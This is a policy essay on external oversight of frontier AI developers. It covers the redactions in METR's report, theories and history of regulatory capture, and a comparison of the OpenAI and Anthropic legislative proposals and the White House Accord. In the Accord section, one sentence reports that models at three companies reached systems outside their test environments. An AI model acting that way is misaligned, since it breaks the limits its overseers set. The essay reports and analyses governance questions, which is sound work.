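Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A report that explains exactly how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help others do the same. Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near misses.

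Anthropic gave a different reason for the November redactions, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a commercial concern, but it can also be a safety concern. If Anthropic has found a cheaper way to train models, publishing it could speed up every competitor, including the careless ones.

Anthropic could justify redacting almost everything worth knowing about AI-accelerated research on the grounds that it would help rivals. The public needs evidence that a method greatly accelerates AI research in order to judge the danger, but rivals could use the same evidence to copy the method. The more alarming the evidence, the stronger the case for redacting it. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is acting out of caution or self-interest.

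On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic could instead explain each redaction. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that they make METR's work hard for others to verify.

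In a reply sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. This seems right, because Anthropic's stated reason is about what rivals would learn, and they would learn nothing from a document that stayed secret. The remaining objection is that it might leak. If each organisation that received a copy had a 2% chance of leaking it, ten organisations would have an 18% chance of at least one leak. That is a reason to limit the number of readers and check their security, but it hardly justifies allowing only one outside reader, whom the developer has approved.

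### Letting someone else see behind the redactions

The quickest remedy would be to show the unredacted evidence to a few more reviewers who have agreed to keep it confidential. METR already has a system that others could copy, with six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A second team could read what METR read at Anthropic and publish a page on whether it agreed, much like the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors. If the teams disagreed about the size of the acceleration, the public would learn something useful without seeing any confidential information.

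The UK's AI Security Institute would be a natural choice as a second reviewer of the evidence, and it could advise Byrne's committee, whose members probably can't interpret training data by themselves. But while access is voluntary, the developer can refuse a second reviewer, as Anthropic has so far refused the committee. Even with a second reviewer, the public would still have to trust someone else's account of the evidence.

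A neutral judge of redactions would address a different problem, which is that the developer currently decides how much secrecy its own interests require. American courts play a similar role for government records. When an agency withholds documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read them in private, and the agency often has to provide an index justifying each deletion. METR's table resembles such an index, except that nobody can overrule the deletions.

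A judge of an AI developer's redactions could ask whether a passage would help a rival and whether a vaguer version would do. Suppose a redacted sentence says that a new method cut the cost of training by 37%. The judge might let the developer withhold the method but require it to publish that the saving was between 25% and 50%. The judge could also set a date for the redaction to expire. If it expired after a year, outsiders would see the evidence too late to act on it, but they could check METR's judgement and decide how much to trust its next report.

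This judge would need technical knowledge, good security and no financial interest in any developer, which is a rare combination. The judge would also need to work quickly. METR published its report a week after finishing work at Anthropic. If each disputed sentence had taken three months to settle, the report would have been somewhat out of date when it appeared. It would be better to publish the redacted version immediately and restore passages as the judge cleared them.

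Neither of these remedies would have saved the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped, because a judge can't release evidence that nobody collected. To get such evidence, reviewers need a legal right of access. The EU's AI Act partly provides one. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that may extend to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. However, officials who check a company's records only when something worries them may not know what to ask for, so the power would be more useful if they could use it to place reviewers inside the company.

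Legislators can also use their existing powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

Compelling developers to give reviewers access could make the evidence worse. METR could compare Anthropic's private doubts with its public Risk Report because staff had written those doubts down. Staff might stop doing so if they expected a legislator to read their doubts aloud at a hearing. A law on access should therefore keep what reviewers read confidential in most cases, but let them report their conclusions, any refusals of access and any redactions that mattered. It should also require developers to create and keep the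 records, since a right to inspect them is of little use if the company can avoid creating them.

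## How industries shape a regulator at its founding

A law giving reviewers access to developers' records would also have to specify which companies it covers and who pays the reviewers. Developers would care about those details more than almost anyone else and would try to influence them. Many older industries have been in the same position, and scholars have argued since the 1950s about how much those industries got what they wanted.

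Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's actions steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. The founding law deserves the closest scrutiny if industries usually capture regulators when they are founded, but even a good law will need defending for decades if regulators usually start out independent and drift.

### Five theories of capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They may want a subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler gave the example of American oil refiners, who sought quotas on imported oil that cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased them equally. He argued that cash would have attracted new refiners wanting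 a share, whereas existing refiners could keep the quotas to themselves.

The public can lose such contests even though it has far more votes. Split among 200 million Americans, $5 billion is $25 each, too little to make most people study oil policy. A refiner might gain millions, so it could afford to hire people to study it full time.

In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a slower process. A scandal or crisis creates public demand for a regulator, which starts out energetic but inexperienced. The public then loses interest, but the industry stays interested and deals with the regulator every day. The regulator comes to value good relations with the industry and ends up mainly protecting the companies it was supposed to control.

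Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed in 1987 that the law creating an agency can determine whom the agency's later decisions favour. The politicians who pass the law know that they can't watch the agency constantly and may soon lose power. They therefore write procedures that favour their supporters, such as rules about who may challenge a decision and who bears the burden of proof. The agency then keeps producing the results they wanted without further instructions. An industry can benefit from this method, but so could environmental groups if they had enough votes in the legislature.

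*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can gain control of an agency by supplying too much information. American agencies must consider every comment on a proposed rule, and nothing limits how long or technical the comments may be. A well-funded company can keep sending studies, letters and objections until smaller groups can no longer afford to read them all. Officials then hear mainly from the company. This can happen even if the officials are determined to resist and the company isn't trying to overwhelm anyone.

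Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using 2,664 comments about American AI policy. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let businesses capture regulators. This is evidence against a simple account in which companies overwhelm officials with research. But comparing comments of equal length leaves out total volume, which is central to Wagner's theory, and the study didn't cover private meetings or phone calls.

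Companies can also influence regulators' views. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that officials more readily adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. In one experiment he describes, participants offered more money to players labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Experiments like this make the mechanism believable, but they involve small sums and strangers, so they can't show how much social influence affects a bank regulator. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that this influence is hard to isolate in real decisions.

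The theories make different predictions about timing:

| Theory | When influence begins | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | At birth, because the industry seeks the law | The industry fights the law and loses |
| McCubbins, Noll and Weingast | At birth, for whichever side writes the procedures | The agency changes course while its procedures stay the same |
| Bernstein | Later, as public attention fades | The agency serves the industry from its first day, or stays strict for decades |
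| Wagner | Once rulemaking starts, under procedures set earlier | Poorer groups keep up with technical disputes and often win |
| Kwak | Mostly later, through contact with the industry | Officials with close industry ties are as strict as their colleagues |

### Founding choices that are hard to undo

Legal definitions can decide a dispute before anyone discusses its merits. In 1992, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as "interest". Under that definition, federal law required the fees to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business because the state's rules were favourable. The Supreme Court accepted the regulator's definition. An AI law will have to define deployment, and if the definition excludes a company's use of its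 own models, a developer could use a powerful model internally without the law applying.

Thresholds determine which companies bear a rule's costs. In the 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Thresholds can also favour small companies. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributes the difference to small firms' political strength. But a rule with no threshold can favour large firms, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug testing requirements, which established companies can afford much more easily than small innovators.

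A regulator's funding can make it compete for the companies it regulates. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was funded by fees from them, and banks had some choice of regulator. According to Kwak, the office seems to have attracted fee-payers by promising lax supervision. It let one bank, IndyMac, backdate new capital to make its finances look healthier. Congress abolished the office in 2010, but only after a financial crisis.

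The founding mandate also affects staffing. Kwak contrasts American bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who want to protect the environment. Before 2010, no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main task, so people seldom joined one for that reason. That year, staff who were setting up a new consumer agency visited a large financial company. An employee of the company's existing regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

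Congress can change the burden of proof later, but that may take decades. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast contrasted American drug law, which requires a company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, with the chemicals law of 1976, which required the government to prove that a substance was dangerous. In 1989, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos. A court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency hadn't justified it well enough, and Congress didn't substantially rewrite the law until 2016.

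The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier AI. Suppose that of ten new models, three are clearly safe, one is clearly dangerous, and the evidence on the other six is unclear. Using the same tests and the same definition of safety, a regulator would allow the release of three models if developers had to prove safety, but nine if the regulator had to prove danger.

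Finally, a founding law can preempt other regulators, or stop them from applying their own rules. In 2003, Citibank's regulator proposed to override more state laws for national banks and received over 2,700 comments. Most comments that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept its central provision. Preemption is especially risky when the new regulator is untested, because it removes the authorities that might have caught its mistakes. It can also spare companies from obeying fifty conflicting laws, so companies that want it aren't necessarily acting in bad faith.

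These choices last partly because changing an American law usually requires agreement from both houses of Congress and the president. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also defend it because it keeps newcomers out. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) concludes that legislators should seldom write special laws for new technologies, since early laws can entrench incumbents and soon go out of date. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as lawsuits for harm. This is a reasonable warning against detailed technical rules, but lawsuits mostly come after the harm and do little to deter a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for. It may be better to write a special law with parts that expire unless legislators renew them.

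### What would prove capture

Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. But every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them and can accuse them of having arranged the result. A ProMarket retrospective also finds that the most famous line in Stigler's article, about industries acquiring regulation, is overstated.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Anyone alleging capture should:

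1. state what the public interest required, in a way that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Showing that an industry had a motive to shape its regulator, and benefited from the result, doesn't prove that it did the shaping. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account hadn't let any new major airline start since 1938. Even there, they consider proof of the industry's role elusive.

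The evidence is much weaker for another celebrated case, the new Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Scholars later blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors, but Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a re-examination of the records that found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

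Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a regulator brings the public $100 million of benefits and costs $40 million. If industry influence wastes $30 million of the benefits, the public still gains $30 million and would be worse off without the regulator. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the influence wastes $70 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off without the regulator, which they call strong capture. They suspect that strong capture is rare, but acknowledge that they may miss some real cases because their standard is demanding.

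That standard suits a historian or legislator deciding whether to condemn an agency, but it is too demanding for someone designing a new one. Designers have good reason to guard against a conflict of interest before anyone can prove that it has done damage.

### Did the railroads want the Interstate Commerce Commission?

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads, and it became the model for later federal commissions. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads were the most important supporters of federal regulation. The usual account had been that farmers and merchants, angry about high and unequal freight charges, forced it on the industry. The railroads had repeatedly agreed to keep prices up and then secretly undercut one another. According to Kolko, they turned to the federal government to control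 this competition and to protect them from more hostile state governments.

The law's requirement that railroads publish their charges and follow them fits this theory, because it made secret discounts harder. But the law also banned pooling, in which competing railroads divide up their traffic or income. Many railroad leaders wanted the government to legalise and enforce pools, so an industry writing the law for itself would probably not have included the ban.

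Other historians found different groups behind the law. Lee Benson emphasised New York merchants, and Gerald Nash independent oil producers in Pennsylvania, who resented the discounts that railroads gave to Standard Oil. Edward Purcell argued that businessmen of many kinds wanted federal help for conflicting reasons. McCraw's *Regulation in America* (1975) notes Benson's conclusion that railroad men supported regulation somewhat reluctantly. Even MasterResource, a free-market blog that credits Kolko with the modern concept of capture, says his railroad book was "not wholly successful" in explaining how the commission came about.

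The most quoted evidence of capture is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to the railroad president Charles Perkins on December 28, 1892. Olney advised Perkins not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean more toward the railroads' view as it got older. Olney became attorney general in 1893, after he wrote the letter. The New York Review of Books once dated it to 1894 and described him as newly appointed to that office, which makes the letter sound like a confession by a government official.

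As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected. It also fits Kolko's thesis poorly. Nearly six years after the law passed, a railroad president was considering trying to get rid of the commission, and his lawyer had to explain why it might be useful. Olney also blamed the commission's weakness on the courts, which had limited its powers, rather than on its founders. His prediction about how the commission would change with age is much closer to Bernstein's theory than to Stigler's.

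The commission's next decades fit neither theory well. Congress gave it real power over freight charges in 1906, and it then refused some large increases that the railroads wanted. The historian Albro Martin blamed it for depriving the railroads of capital and causing their decline. McCraw thinks this puts too little weight on competition from trucks and cars, but the refusals still make the commission a poor example of an agency controlled by its industry.

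The later evidence for capture is stronger. In 1935, Congress extended the commission's authority to long-distance trucking, the railroads' new competitor. Stigler observes that the number of licensed trucking companies then fell steadily while the freight they carried grew immensely, even though the commission was receiving over 5,000 applications a year by the 1960s. This looks like protection for existing companies. It supports Bernstein's view that agencies drift toward the industries they regulate, but it also partly supports Stigler, because the protection depended on a new law. A major expansion of an agency's powers gives the industry another chance to shape it, so an agency that was founded well can still be captured later.

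### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The American government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress passed a law allowing private companies to own reactors. The law also told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Commissioners who delayed a reactor because they doubted its safety were therefore also delaying the industry they were supposed to encourage.

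The conflict soon became visible. In 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The commission initially withheld their report and granted a construction permit anyway. It argued that the companies could settle the safety questions before the reactor started up, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. By then the companies had spent several years and a lot of money on the site, which would have made a refusal much harder. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without a significant release of radiation.

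By the early 1970s, the commission had lost much of its credibility as a safety regulator. In 1971, a federal court ruled that its procedures made a mockery of a new environmental law. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own experts doubted that the emergency cooling systems in reactors would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

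Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, but electricity companies were hesitant, and the government had to attract them with subsidies and a limit on their liability for accidents. This founding is therefore a poor example of an industry acquiring its regulator. It fits McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's account better, since politicians wrote their aims into the law and the agency pursued them for twenty years. It doesn't clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's third condition, because the bias began with Congress.

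After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people said the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling. Moss and Carpenter describe research showing that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it to favor the industry by giving it goals that could conflict. A government that told an AI regulator to keep the country ahead of its rivals would repeat this mistake, even if no developer had lobbied for that goal.

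Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission removed the legal conflict, but the new regulator inherited much of the old agency's staff and many of its rules. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work. Promotion and regulation are much easier to assign to different agencies at the start than to separate after twenty years of hiring.

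### When an industry wants weaker rules

Stigler wrote mainly about industries that use regulation against their competitors. Carpenter and Moss add that an industry can capture policy by weakening or preventing regulation, which they call corrosive capture. Signs include rules that an agency stops enforcing, companies that choose the most lenient regulator, and federal officials who override stricter state laws without replacing them. They think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than attempts to keep out rivals.

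Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation as a response to capture, which makes sense if a regulator mainly protects established companies. In corrosive capture, however, the industry has weakened the regulator, and deregulation would give the industry the rest of what it wanted. A developer that helped keep external oversight weak and then called it inadequate would be describing the regime accurately while benefiting from its own lobbying.

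The same three conditions apply to corrosive capture. Legislators may reject a rule because it is badly written or because they sincerely think it would do more harm than good. An industry may be pleased with the result without having caused it.

### What an industry's support shows

A rule can benefit a company by hurting its competitors, heading off a stricter rule, or replacing a confusing mixture of state laws. The company may also support the rule because the rule is good. Careful companies benefit if the law stops careless ones from undercutting them, and customers may buy more from an industry they trust.

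Suppose 20% of proposed rules are captured, and large companies support 90% of the captured ones and 60% of the others. Out of 100 rules, they would support 18 captured ones and 48 others, so their support for a rule should raise the estimated chance that it is captured only from 20% to 27% (18/66).

Evidence about how the rule changed is more useful than a public endorsement, because a private request followed by a matching change is much harder to explain innocently. Suppose a company privately asked for an exemption that nobody else wanted, and the exemption appeared in the next draft. Using invented percentages, if that happens with half of captured rules and 5% of others, the chance that the rule was captured rises from 27% to about 79%.

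Industry opposition to a regulator is as ambiguous as industry support. Perkins considered fighting a commission that his lawyer thought would be useful to railroads, so an industry can misjudge its own interests. Companies may also object loudly to a rule they could accept, hoping to get a weaker one. When AI developers endorse or attack an oversight bill, outsiders can learn more from comparing its drafts and finding out who asked for each change than from the developers' public positions.

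## Who is writing the oversight rules for frontier AI

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed proposal for an American law on frontier AI. In September, both signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that committed them to much less. The three texts differ most in what they let developers judge for themselves.

### OpenAI's blueprint

In its June 2 blueprint, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. It proposed that Congress turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law that preempts state laws on the same frontier safety risks. CAISI would become a permanent institution that evaluates the most capable models before release and recommends precautions, but developers would still decide whether to release them.

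Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, marked up the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology and found that it specifies preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds at which duties begin, or the institutions that would assess developers. For example, the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the term helps determine what developers must evaluate, which employees' warnings get legal protection, and when a company is liable. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents operators must report.

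Congress could preempt state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to hire staff and develop tests. If Congress preempted them in 2027 and CAISI wasn't ready until 2030, developers would go three years without either the state laws or a working federal replacement.

OpenAI's text partly answers this objection, because it calls for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that CAISI is able to carry it out. Congress could remove the ambiguity by keeping state laws in force until someone other than the developers certifies that CAISI is ready.

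Khan thinks the industry's most lasting influence would come through the measurements. CAISI would write the methods for tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but it would work on them with the developers and rely on data they supplied. Anthropic's dispute with METR over whether a twofold speedup had occurred gives some idea of how much can depend on how a speedup is defined. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but would limit their influence by having CAISI publish its methods, get them independently validated and keep the final say over them.

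The blueprint also assumes that private assessors, certified by CAISI, will do much of the assessment. Governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too many companies to assess themselves. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker and would avoid having developers pay their own assessors. This argument seems good for now, but it would weaken if the number of models and internal uses grew quickly. Using government assessors would also create conflicts of interest, because CAISI would have to recruit from the companies it assesses. The blueprint encourages such hiring but includes no cooling-off periods or rules on when staff must step aside.

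### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's framework would keep state laws in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the federal law would displace state rules only on the functions Congress had taken over, and courts would resolve unclear cases in favour of the states. Complying with the federal law would not shield a developer from lawsuits. These terms would largely prevent the gap that Khan fears, although they make Anthropic's own proposal the standard for judging whether a federal law is strong enough.

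Anthropic is also much more specific about which companies the law would cover. It would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The computing threshold is fairly easy to reach. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $14 million. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold. The financial conditions would therefore largely determine who was covered.

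Anthropic doesn't list the companies it expects the law to cover, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself are all far above the financial thresholds. A startup that trained a $14 million model and earned $50 million a year would be exempt, and so would a company that spent $900 million on research and earned $400 million, however dangerous its model. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

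Because the framework exempts small companies, it would do little to keep startups out of the industry, but it could still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a startup reaches the frontier.

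Anthropic defines its terms more completely than OpenAI does but offers hardly more on measurement. Its framework would require developers to describe how they evaluate each risk, but it sets no numerical threshold for a "significant risk" of catastrophe. Developers would also have to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, although Anthropic concedes that there isn't yet a mature supply of evaluators. To stop developers from choosing a lenient one, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random. Anthropic presents this as an option for legislators, along with licensing and pooled funding.

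One option in the framework would let a government agency judge for itself whether oversight is adequate. The agency could act if an evaluator was too conflicted or unqualified, or had too little time or access. It could fine the developer, stop it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

Anthropic suggests a safeguard that would forbid the oversight agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose a developer and a well-qualified evaluator both conclude that a model is safe enough, but the agency's scientists think it could help someone build a biological weapon. If the evaluator had enough time and access, the agency could not act. The safeguard would protect companies from an official who wanted to punish them for political reasons, which is a reasonable concern. But it would also let an evaluator whom the developer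 might have chosen clear a model that the government considered dangerous.

### The White House Accord

During the summer, developers also tried to shape standards in direct talks with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes a proposal by AI executives to G7 leaders that governments and companies share some oversight responsibilities through a common standard-setting process. Brookings recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

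The White House and Anthropic were discussing how to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards, according to a Politico story summarised in *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026). The resulting standard could help officials decide when to intervene. At the time, Anthropic was trying to get the government to lift restrictions on two of its models after a dispute over a security flaw. Officials had good reason to consult the company that understood the flaw best, but Anthropic stood to gain from a standard that made such flaws look less serious.

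In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Three of them had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

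1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

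The Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called the Accord "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

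In the third layer, an external auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so if its policy were to monitor 5% of its AI agents' work, an auditor could confirm that it monitored exactly 5% and find nothing wrong. The Accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 5% is enough.

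The four layers also don't specify who counts as a qualified auditor, who chooses and pays the auditor, or whether the public sees the results. Nobody outside the company judges whether the audit was good enough. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, but the committee's members are company directors, and the Accord doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check their independence.

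The Accord's critics and supporters largely agree about what it does. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a largely positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

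Some auditors want the government to fill the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules for auditors would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Auditors' experience in Gujarat supports this. But Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so accreditation rules could also protect it from cheaper competitors. Rules for auditors, too, can attract the kind of lobbying that Stigler described.

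| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding if Congress enacts it | Binding if Congress enacts it | None |
| Who develops the tests | CAISI, working with developers | Mostly developers and their evaluators | Each company, with standards agreed among the signatories |
| Who approves outside reviewers | CAISI certifies assessors | An agency could license or rate them | Not specified |
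| Who outside the company can block a release | Nobody | An agency or court, on listed grounds | Nobody |
| State laws on frontier safety | Preempted | Kept unless a federal law is at least as strong | Unaffected |

Amodei asked for considerably more on November 30, the date given in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Part 2 of his essay set out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier. He wrote that the Accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. That is a generous reading of the third layer, which requires an outside assessment but no employee-like access.

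### Influence through expertise and money

Publishing proposals is only the most visible way developers influence the rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or getting officials to focus on some issues and neglect others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts worried mainly about missing rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. These interviews help identify where to look for influence, but 17 people's impressions can't measure how much it changed any policy.

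OpenAI's blueprint could be an example of agenda-setting. Khan notes that it defines safety as preventing catastrophes and omits privacy, fraud and discrimination, which account for most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies. Khan considers this focus defensible, since catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but also convenient for developers. Anthropic's framework also focuses on catastrophes, but it would leave states free to regulate other harms.

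Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety techniques and evaluations to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The Accord fits this description quite well, because the companies promised internal controls and audits as the president endorsed self-policing. But safety concerns can also support stricter rules. Anthropic used evidence of dangerous capabilities to argue that the disclosure required by state laws was no longer enough.

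In a study of public comments, Tran and colleagues found little evidence that businesses overwhelm officials with research, but they counted trade associations separately from businesses. In comments of the same length, associations cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as individual companies, so companies may leave much of the technical argument to the groups that represent them. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The researchers also think industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, which their data do not cover.

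Developers also spend money to promote their views. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million lobbying on all its interests. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over separate state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

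These sums make it hard to treat frontier developers as an industry with one set of demands, but they don't show who is winning. A candidate who receives money may already have held the donor's views, and a group can spend heavily and still lose.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture at least twice. In October 2025, he wrote that the company was using fear to pursue regulatory capture and was damaging startups by encouraging state laws. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also used the term for Amodei's November plan. Sacks had welcomed the Accord, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

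Amodei replied to the first accusation that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's SB 53. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make little sense. Both points count against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but it could still benefit from burdening other large developers.

Karpf's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks government should regulate AI developers more aggressively, and objects to letting them design the regulation. In his view, Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He accepts that banks have supervisors working inside them, but points out that the government requires it.

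Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside will eventually apply to join the company, and that evaluators who earn the same will probably get their money from people invested in it. This is a serious objection to relying on embedded evaluators without a law. A pooled fund could pay competitive salaries without giving any one developer control over them, but making the fund compulsory would require the government.

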